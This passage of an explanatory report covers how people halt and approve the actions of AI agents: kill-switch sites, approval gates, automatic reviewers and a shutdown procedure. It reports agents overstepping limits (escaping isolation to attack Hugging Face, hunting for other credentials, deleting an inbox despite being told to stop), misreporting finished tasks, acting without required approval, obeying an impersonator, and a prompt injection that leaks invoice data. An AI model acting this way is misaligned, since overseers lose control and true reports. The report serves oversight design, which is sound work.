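# Kill switches, user approval and resource cut-off as controls on autonomous AI

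## How an AI agent runs and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, with little supervision. It might book travel, fix a company's code or pay the company's bills. People control an agent in three main ways: they approve its actions in advance, halt it while it runs, or cut off the money, chips and electricity it runs on. In public debate, people often call all of these a kill switch, but in the strict sense the term means any mechanism that halts a running AI system on command.

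The idea of a kill switch comes from machinery, where it fits well. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a factory has "one big switch" for all its machines, while the AI version is still "more of an aspiration than a reality". Part of the difficulty is that an agent's parts run on different machines, which usually belong to different firms, and switching off one part can leave the others working.

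### One order of varnish

Suppose a joinery workshop with nine employees uses an agent to buy its supplies. The agent has two main parts. The model, which an AI company runs on its own servers, takes in text and produces text. The agent program is ordinary software that sends requests to the model and carries out the actions in the model's output. The workshop runs this program on a server rented from a cloud company. The program also holds credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let it use an account or service. Here they give it access to an account with each supplier, a payment card and an email account.

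One morning the stock list shows two tins of varnish. The program sends the model the workshop's standing instructions, the stock list and a description of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the ordering tool, a supplier and twenty tins of varnish. The program checks the call against any rules the workshop has set, attaches the login and card details, and sends the order to the supplier's website. The website checks the login, records the order, charges the card $600 and returns a confirmation. The program passes the confirmation to the model as new text, and the model may then write an email to the foreman or an order for glue. By the afternoon a warehouse worker is loading the tins onto a van.

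Until the program acts, there is only text. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, draws the practical consequence. A tool call does nothing unless the program that holds the account executes it, and that is just as true of output in which a model resists its own shutdown. Since the program is conventional software, conventional measures stop it whatever the model produces: somebody revokes a credential, closes an account or cuts a connection. (In a large deployment "the program" is really several, including one that drives the model and others that connect it to outside services.)

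Typing "stop" to the agent is a much weaker measure. The model receives the word as more text, and its next output may or may not comply. The agent may also obey the wrong person. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. In the report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) therefore advise developers to put shutdown in the system surrounding the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with it.

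### Six places to interrupt it

Perez counts at least six sites at which somebody can interrupt a running agent. None of them stops everything.

| Site | What a halt achieves | What survives it | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No further output, so no new tool calls | Tool calls already issued may still go through | The model's provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses access to a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or take another route | The deployer (here, the workshop) |
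| The program's server | The program stops | The program can start again elsewhere, and the model still serves others | The deployer or a cloud company |
| The model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already under way | The model's provider |
| The chips | The processors are no longer available | Chips already in use, where the only control is on buying them | A chip maker or regulator |
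| The power supply | The equipment stops | Effects elsewhere, though the cut may corrupt the logs | An electricity company or data centre |

The workshop's owner can reach two of these directly. She can revoke the supplier login, but the program will then receive an error and pass it to the model, whose next output may well be an order to a different supplier. She can also shut down the rented server, which stops the loop between program and model unless something restarts the program. Many cloud services restart failed programs automatically.

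The AI company can suspend the workshop's access to the model, which stops new tool calls from that model but doesn't recall an order the program has already sent to the supplier. If the workshop has set up a second company's model as a fallback, the purchasing may continue. Shutting down the model's servers would be a disproportionate way to stop one workshop's varnish orders, because it would cut off every other customer those servers handle.

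Chips and electricity are even further removed from the agent. Export controls, currently the main legal restriction on AI chips, govern who may acquire the chips but not what the chips do afterwards. Cutting the power affects only the equipment on that supply, and it can destroy records investigators would need to work out what the agent did. Perez surveyed laws and found none in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power.

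Perez acknowledges that his list is incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software components. They broke out to the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez treats the agents' message channel as another site where they can be interrupted. The incident also suggests that the target can stop the agents, since Hugging Face ended the intrusion with its own defences before it knew whose agents they were. Likewise, the varnish supplier could close the workshop's account without knowing anything about the model behind the orders.

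*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), arranges the options by "intervention level", from hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has one or more owners, who have the technical ability to carry out a shutdown and need not be the AI system's developer. The briefing adds to Perez's list by considering how broad each action is. A network operator can block a single internet address or sever the links between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions do more collateral damage, so the right choice depends on the incident. Against a criminal who is misusing a commercial model, CSET suggests measures such as blocking the criminal's address or restricting their access. An agent that has escaped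 its test environment without the company noticing may require several broader measures at once, which would have to be coordinated.

Anyone who orders a stop therefore first needs to know where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to confirm that it worked. For the workshop this takes a few minutes. If the agent starts buying varnish by the hundred tins, the obvious step is to suspend the supplier login, and the account will show whether the orders have stopped. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, tells Hall that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that doing the same globally would be close to impossible.

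### What a halt does not undo

Suppose the owner does everything right and the agent is off at eleven o'clock. The $600 card payment has still gone through, the supplier still has the order, and the foreman still has an email about the coming varnish delivery. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping. Messages, payments, orders, calendar entries and altered records, including records in the deployer's own systems, all remain after a halt at any of the six sites. Actions still pending elsewhere go ahead.

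Reversing those effects is a separate job, which Bengio and colleagues assign to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs. That may be the deployer, the platform company or both. They cite a proposal from Google Cloud for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse each group as a unit. This works for changes to a database the operator controls. It helps much less with varnish that has already shipped, because another firm has to agree to take it back. Cancelling an order is also a new action that needs a working login, so an owner who has just revoked the agent's credentials needs her own.

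### Stopping a machine safely

Engineers have long had terms for the ways to stop a dangerous machine. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. The *Glossary* of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, describes this as an uncontrolled stop in which the arm may leave its programmed path because every joint brakes as fast as it can. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest along its path, then cuts it. A category 2 stop is controlled and leaves the power on. According to *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, only categories 0 and 1 may be used in an emergency.

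The distinction applies fairly directly to software. Killing the workshop's server in the middle of an order resembles category 0. If this happens after the supplier has charged the card but before the program has recorded the purchase, the program may find no varnish order when it restarts and buy the varnish again. The equivalent of category 1 is to refuse new tool calls, wait for the confirmation, record what is outstanding and then shut down. The agent still holds its credentials during this delay, which is worth accepting to avoid a duplicate varnish order but would be far too dangerous if the agent were emptying a bank account.

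A controlled stop aims for a safe state, in which people can leave the halted system, and whatever depends on it, without further harm. Switching the system off does not always achieve this. In a chemical plant, the standard example, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. As a backup, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves moves the plant to its safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Designers commonly make this system fail-safe, so that a loss of power or signal also moves the process towards the safe state.

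The freight train at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, had no such protection. In July 2013, Perez recounts, it was parked on a slope above the town with 7.7 million litres of crude oil, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. No engine was then running to supply the air brakes, and their pressure leaked away. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes, so shutting down the locomotive left the train unsafe. It rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people.

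Safety equipment can also be attacked. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it because it accidentally triggered a shutdown, so the fail-safe design worked in that case.

There is much less agreement on what counts as a safe state for an agent. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt in a safe state but does not define the term. For the workshop, a reasonable safe state would mean that open orders are listed, no payments are half-finished, the agent's credentials are suspended, and an employee knows that glue purchases have stopped.

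### Stopping on command and running on permission

Most of the halts described so far happen when a person or device gives a command. Other controls let the system run only while it has permission, so it stops when that permission lapses.

Machine safety rules use both stop signals and the loss of a required signal to halt machines, sometimes in the same clause. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically when it receives a stop signal, and also when no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Autonomous mobile machinery with a remote supervisory function must be unable to operate while that function is inactive. Workers who program industrial robots at close quarters often carry a control with a three-position switch, which OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes in its technical manual. The worker has to hold the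 switch in the centre position, and the robot stops moving if the worker lets go or clenches it in fright. London's Metropolitan Railway applied the same logic in 1898, when a driver who heard a warning charge explode on the track and then saw no further signal had to treat the missing signal as a danger signal.

A system controlled by a stop command keeps running if the command never arrives, while a system that needs permission to run stops if the permission never arrives, even when nothing is wrong with it. A stop command may fail to arrive because a link is broken, the operator has not noticed the problem, or the agent has blocked the message. Requiring permission therefore suits cases where an unnecessary stop does little harm but an unwanted run could do a great deal. It also makes whoever issues the permission a single point of failure for every system that depends on it.

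Cutting off electricity and halting a running agent both require someone to give a command. In a data centre, backup batteries and generators keep the power on for a while after the grid supply is cut. Controls on money fall between commands and permissions. A cap of $1,000 a month on the workshop's card is a permission that runs out by itself, while freezing the card requires a call to the bank.

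Chips on sale now generally run for whoever has them, but Nitzberg suggests building data-centre chips that operate only if they receive a signal every minute. Other designs use specially designed chips that stop working without an operating licence, which is a signed permission that expires. Perez observes that renewal of this kind "reverses the default", though its value still depends on who decides whether to renew, and on what evidence.

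Of these controls, approval can grant the shortest permission, for as little as a single action. At an approval gate, the agent's varnish order waits until a person, or a rule that a person has set, allows it. Pre-authorisation extends permission to a class of actions, such as any order under $200 from a supplier the workshop already uses.

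## User approval before an action is carried out

Suppose the workshop's owner pre-authorises orders under $200 from the usual suppliers and sends anything larger to the foreman for approval. The next varnish order, twenty tins for $600, then goes through seven steps:

1. The model returns a tool call that names the supplier, the product, the quantity and the price.
2. The gate compares the call with the owner's rules, which can allow it, refuse it or send it to a person. At $600, it goes to the foreman.
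3. The foreman's phone shows him what the agent wants to do.
4. He approves the order, refuses it or changes it. If he is at lunch, the order waits.
5. The gate releases the supplier login, which it has kept out of the agent's reach until now, for this order only.
6. The program places the order and receives the supplier's confirmation.
7. The gate records the request, what the foreman saw, what he decided and what happened.

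The rule check depends on knowing what each tool does. The gate in Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* is a small program between the agent and its tools. A language model reads each tool's description and sorts the tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and ordinary code then applies the user's rules. If several rules match, the strictest applies. If none matches, or the classification is uncertain, the gate prompts the user to decide. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked got through because the model had misclassified them. The model also classified tools only by what they do in general, so it could not distinguish an order for one tin from an order for a thousand.

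A person asked to approve an action can judge only what is on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an approval request repeat the user's original instruction word for word, show the exact action that will run, state its effect in combination with earlier steps, and link each claim to the evidence. The details should come from a record of the agent's actual tool calls rather than from the agent's own description. For example, a foreman who sees only "Restock varnish?" has nothing to check, so the request should state that the agent will order twenty tins for $600, that two are in stock, and that there is a standing instruction to keep ten on the shelf.

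His approval must also apply only to that exact order. If the quantity changes to two hundred after he taps "approve", the gate should treat the order as a new request. Hossain and colleagues cite research on coding agents in which the action that ran could differ from the one the user had approved. Researchers call this failure approval laundering.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

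### Why the gate sits outside the model

The simplest gate is a sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to ask first, but the agent may not follow it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A gate that holds the supplier login can keep an order from going out even if the agent ignores its instructions.

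User approval works only if the approval step controls every route to the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Similarly, if a workshop's card number is in an old email that the agent can read, the agent may still be able to make a purchase that the foreman refused.

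Commercial products do not always make it clear whether the user or the model decides if an action needs approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 permission designs and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot they chose the setting "Needs approval", yet Claude created an email draft without asking. In the browser's log, the request carried a marker waiving approval, and when they asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The draft was a minor action, but a model had decided whether approval was required, and users could not turn this off without either blocking the tool or always allowing it. Michael and Roesner found a similar pattern across the products, in which frequent approval requests create an appearance of control while automated decisions that users cannot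 see or adjust reduce their actual control.

A model can serve as the reviewer if it is separate from the agent. Anthropic's automatic reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the contents of web pages and files, which might contain malicious instructions. When Anthropic gave the reviewer the full text, it did worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. Such a reviewer still makes mistakes, so a fixed rule, such as a $200 limit, is better wherever it can express what the owner wants, because enforcing it requires no judgement.

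### Approving an action, a plan or a class of actions

An owner can ask for approval at several levels of detail, and can require more than one person to give it.

| What people approve | Workshop example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | The foreman sees every order and email | He can catch an error just before it takes effect | Many requests, nearly all routine |
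| A whole plan | The owner approves a month's purchasing | She can spot a misunderstanding early | Later actions may depart from the plan |
| A class of actions, in advance | Any order under $200 from a known supplier | No waiting | The rule may be too broad, or may not fit a later case |
| One action, by two people | The owner and the bookkeeper both approve a new supplier | One careless or dishonest person is not enough | Slow, and each may rely on the other |

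People seem to read plans more critically than individual requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Part of the gap is probably because a user who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach. Still, reviewing plans suits the problems that developers describe. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. However, an approved plan constrains the agent only if the approval gate also checks later tool calls against the plan.

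Approving actions in advance avoids most of the waiting, but people tend to write rules that are too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a general-purpose language such as Python. That is close to unlimited permission, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

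Withdrawing permission can be difficult too. Only six of the 21 designs that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way to revoke access to a folder within a session. Permission to spend money can be firmer when the payment system itself enforces a limit the user has signed.

Yan tested whether advance rules protect ordinary users, and the result was discouraging. In the study, 113 US residents from outside the software industry each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions by a personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model had escalated, including all seven that overreached.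 The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group with advance rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, against 60% for the group that reviewed every action and 54% for the group with the model's help. Careless "allow" rules let through only 15 overreaching actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they saw. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment cannot show this. No real money or data was at stake, and Yan added participants to the advance-rules group after the initial random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the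 difference from the group that reviewed every action remained statistically reliable.

Requiring two approvals helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each catches 30% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, together they catch 51%. They will do worse if both read the same misleading summary, or if each assumes the other has checked the action.

### How people use approval prompts

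Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked users by default to approve its commands and file changes. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and later reported 97%. Careful reviewers could also produce rates this high, because if one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who makes no mistakes accepts 99.9%.

Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with approval prompts switched off. Anthropic found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that users approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. According to Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved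 from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic cautions that some of them may just have been changing the default settings to suit their preferences.

A user can interrupt a slow rewrite of code and undo it, but cannot stop a payment that has already gone through. Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, in its summary of the same study. These questions are useful, but the model decides when to ask them.

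Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out whether people notice dangerous approval requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

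Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic reviewer the default, which it did that month for most individual and small-team subscribers. The testers worked in a practice environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Even so, fewer than one in seven refused a plainly dangerous command, and the refusal rate was even lower among those who had already clicked through many requests.

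People did better in experiments where bad requests were common. Yan's participants blocked 60% of overreaching actions when asked to approve every action, and about two in five of the actions were overreaching. Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers judge twelve requests each, half of them harmful. With a conventional short prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the pattern is plausible. Someone who sees a bad request every few minutes keeps looking for the next one, whereas most real approvers see them far less often.

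### Automation bias, falling vigilance and approval fatigue

Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to an automated system and do less checking of their own. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, writes that people overlook problems the system has not flagged and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a foreman who reads an AI system's report that varnish is low might approve the order without checking the shelf.

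Vigilance falls because attention drifts during long periods when nothing goes wrong, even in people who mean to stay alert. Approval fatigue comes instead from the number of requests. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and after enough interruptions they click to make the prompt go away. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately.

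Knowing the risks does not seem to make people more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was similar, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% among those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected the comparison because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

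People may not notice their own lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that lapses often went unnoticed in a preliminary study of 12 AI users. That finding led to a controlled experiment with 36 programmers. Interviews with 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) indicate that the developers mostly spot-check and rely on rules of thumb, although the tasks they delegated were fairly small and easy to check afterwards.

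Better displays can make users overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface to help people find errors in the record of an agent's work. According to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the interface raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. The participants were employees of a large technology company who had all used agents before, so inexperience with agents does not explain the result.

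### Oversight that reassures without controlling

Green argues that weak human checks can do harm beyond missing errors. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, such as those that advise judges on whether to release a defendant. Twenty restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. One of the 41 is the proposal for the EU's AI Act, which is now law and requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

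He first argues that people cannot do the job these policies give them. They are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, and tend to overrule it in the wrong cases. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. It is also odd for an agency to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

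Green concludes that the human check makes a faulty system acceptable without making it safe, and shifts blame to whoever carried out the check. His example is a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after a false facial-recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the police operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective. He proposes that agencies be allowed to use an algorithm only after they have shown that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and after public review and approval.

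Green's evidence may apply to some approvals of agents' actions more than others. Much of it concerns predictions about people, where nobody can look up the right answer when making the decision. The foreman is better placed, because he can count the tins and knows what the workshop needs. A developer reviewing thousands of lines of unfamiliar code is closer to the judge's position, and 69% of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce.

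Green's arguments about reassurance and blame carry over more directly. Yan's participants reported a high degree of control under all three designs, even though between 40% and 60% of the overreaching actions went through. If the agent buys two hundred tins and the foreman approved the order as his hundredth request of the day, the owner may be tempted to blame him, but she set up the process that sent him a hundred requests. She could test that process beforehand, much as Anthropic did, by adding a few absurd orders to his queue and counting how many he refuses.

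### Fewer gates, placed by risk

One reply to Green is that people can review agents well if they have less to review. Bengio and colleagues report growing support for "graduated autonomy", in which the amount of human checking depends on the task's length and stakes. Similarly, 65% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even when its automatic reviewer is on.

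Reviewing only the riskiest actions can catch many more harmful ones than reviewing everything. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, which is one every five days on average. A reviewer who checks every action gets tired and catches 30% of the harmful ones. If he instead checks only the 20 riskiest actions each day, which include 80% of the harmful ones, and catches 90% of those, he catches 72% of all harmful actions.

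| | Review all 200 | Review the riskiest 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among those he reviews, per day | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Share he catches | 30% | 90% |
| Harmful actions he reviews but misses | 0.14 | 0.016 |
| Harmful actions he never sees | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total missed per day | 0.14 | 0.056 |
| Average time between misses | 7 days | 18 days |

The second reviewer lets through 60% fewer harmful actions than the first while reviewing a tenth as many requests. One in 125 of the requests he reviews is harmful, instead of one in 1,000, which may help him stay alert. He can also give each request more time. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically spent 16 seconds on a short prompt. In the time the first reviewer would take to check 200 requests at that pace, the second could spend more than two and a half minutes on each of his 20.

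The result depends heavily on the ranking. If the selected 20 actions include 80% of the harmful ones, the reviewer does better than the 30% caught by reviewing everything as long as he catches more than 37.5% of the harmful actions he sees. If the ranking is no better than chance, the 20 include only a tenth of the harmful actions, and he misses 0.182 harmful actions a day, which is worse than reviewing everything. The example also counts every harmful action equally, but a sensible ranking would put a rare payment of $50,000 above a common mistake involving glue.

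Claude Code's automatic mode shows how a ranking might work. The agent can read files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because users can undo those edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project go to the automatic reviewer, which looks for actions that destroy data, send it outside, weaken security or bypass a check. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

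The same sort of reviewer could check the 180 actions that the person in the example never sees. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. With a 17% miss rate, it would cut the total missed in the example to about 0.023 a day, or one every six weeks. That estimate is probably optimistic, because an action that looks harmless enough to be ranked low may also look harmless to the reviewer.

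The remaining approval steps can also require more of the person. Green doubts that better design can fully repair human oversight, but considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. The foreman could enter how many tins he thinks the workshop needs before seeing the agent's order.

### When every step looks harmless

If the owner pre-authorises orders of up to $200, the agent can still place ten orders of $190 without further approval, spending $1,900 in total. The owner can fix this particular gap by also limiting the running total.

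Some guidance relies instead on checkpoints, which pause the agent after a set number of tool calls or a set time without supervision. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* objects that the agent may have taken the important actions before the checkpoint, whereas a gate holds them back. A checkpoint after every ten orders would reveal the pattern, but only after the workshop had spent the $1,900.

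The information an agent discloses over several steps is harder to track than the money it spends. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request gives no sign that the file contains raw invoice data copied several steps earlier.

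People approve fewer harmful requests when they see more of the history behind them. Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups a different display. With only a short description, participants approved 55% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. The last group saw the same information arranged around a plain statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, and approved 24%. With only 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two groups could be chance. The extra information also reduced approval of harmless requests from 92% to 86%, and the typical decision took twice as long. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the statement made no difference, and the last two groups each approved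 7 of 30 harmful requests.

Software can trace where an agent's files came from when people lack the patience to. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files each new file was made from, so that a file such as report.csv stays linked to its raw data. In simulated attacks on agents that ran on two small open models, 52 of 120 runs with one model and 58 of 120 with the other ended in an unauthorised action. When a gate blocked every action that the monitor flagged or could not resolve, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed only four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. The monitor needs a full record of the agent's activity, though. When part of that record was missing, blocking every unclear case cut the completion of harmless tasks to 77%.

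Delegation can also hide where an action began. When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the second agent receives the first agent's instructions in the place where a user's request would normally be. A gate that looks only at the second agent will then treat an unauthorised task as a user request. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user wrote, and checks the second agent's actions again when the results come back.

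## Stopping an agent that is already running

Approval gates let some harmful actions through, and people may notice a problem only after a run of actions that each looked fine. Somebody then has to stop the agent partway through its work. The Singapore Consensus includes a principle of interruptibility, under which human operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with these controls. The response should also fit the problem, from slowing or pausing the agent, to isolating it, to shutting it down completely.

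### From one session to the whole model

The narrowest software stop pauses a session, which is a single conversation or task. If the foreman pauses the session in which the workshop's agent is comparing varnish prices, any work the agent has started elsewhere will continue. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, a timer prompts the agent to look for work every 30 minutes by default, and scheduled tasks can run in their own sessions. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed and attacked a group of OpenClaw agents for two weeks. When one researcher asked an agent to keep an eye on a file, it started two background scripts with no end condition, which would have kept running even if the chat had been paused, and reported that the setup was complete.

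Disabling a tool removes one ability from the agent in all its sessions. Without the ordering tool, the workshop's agent can still check stock and answer the foreman's questions. It can also still send email, so it may next email the supplier to ask for varnish.

Revoking a credential makes the supplier's website reject the login whichever program presents it, including a copy the owner doesn't know about. However, programs often exchange one long-lived key for several temporary ones, and may pass these to sub-agents, which are agents that the main agent starts to handle part of a task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing agents partly through contracts, would have revocation cancel every credential derived from the original, including those of sub-agents. But some services accept a temporary key until it expires, without checking whether anyone has revoked the key it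 came from. The owner therefore needs to know how long the temporary keys last, because fifteen minutes may be tolerable but a month is not.

Suspending an account disables all its credentials at once, including any the owner has forgotten. It also locks out people who share the account with the agent. A bookkeeper, for example, could no longer download a supplier's invoices or cancel an order for varnish.

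The broadest of these measures cuts off the agent's access to the model. The AI company can disable the workshop's key, or the workshop can block requests at a gateway between its agents and the model. The agent then can't make any new tool calls, but a background script that doesn't need the model keeps running.

When shutting down an agent would cause a significant loss, *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing what the agent may do instead. For example, the owner could let the agent keep buying glue from one supplier while she investigates the varnish.

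### A procedure for the workshop

Suppose that at 10:40 the foreman discovers that the agent has ordered 200 tins of varnish from each of three suppliers. A sub-agent is asking a fourth supplier for a quote, and a job that runs every night reorders anything that is low. The owner could take these steps:

1. **Block new purchases.** She sets the approval gate to refuse every order and suspends the supplier logins that the agent uses. Her own logins keep working.
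2. **Keep new work from starting.** She pauses the task queue and the nightly job, and turns off automatic retries and restarts.
3. **Let actions under way finish.** She allows a short, fixed time, perhaps 30 seconds, or none if the actions are doing serious harm.
4. **Stop everything the agent started.** She ends the agent program, the sub-agent and any background scripts, and revokes the credentials of each.
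5. **Save the records.** She copies the logs, the queue and the agent's files before anyone deletes or rebuilds the server.
6. **Find out what has already gone out.** She compares the agent's log with the supplier accounts, the card statement and the sent mail, then cancels what she can from her own login and telephones the suppliers about the rest.
7. **Check that activity has ceased.** She watches for new orders, emails and requests to the model until after the next scheduled job would have run.
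8. **Restart deliberately.** Once she has found the fault, she clears the old tasks from the queue, issues new credentials and supervises the first order.

Blocking the agent's purchases comes first because finding and stopping every part of the agent may take a while. If it placed a $600 order every 20 seconds, a five-minute search for the right server would cost $9,000.

The queue needs attention early because the program may keep a blocked order and try it again later, perhaps just after the owner restores the login. If she ends the program before turning off automatic restarts, the cloud service may start it again while she is on the phone to a supplier.

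Step 4 is hard without a list of what the agent can start. A stop at any one of Perez's six sites may leave work running at another, and stopping the workshop's own server will not stop a sub-agent on a different company's servers. Giving each sub-agent and scheduled job its own identity and credentials from the start helps the owner see which ones are still active. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments, also protects against leftover work by issuing new credentials whenever an environment restarts, which makes the old ones useless.

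For step 7, the owner shouldn't rely on the agent's own reports. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it still replied whenever somebody new addressed it because it had no way to block incoming messages. The supplier accounts, the bank and the mail server are better places to look. With OpenClaw's default timer, the owner should wait for at least half an hour of silence, then check again the next morning because the workshop has a nightly job.

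### Actions that land after the stop

Even a stop button in the agent program may not do what its label suggests. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks (toolkits for building agent programs), including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tests used small programs with no AI model, so the results depended only on the frameworks.

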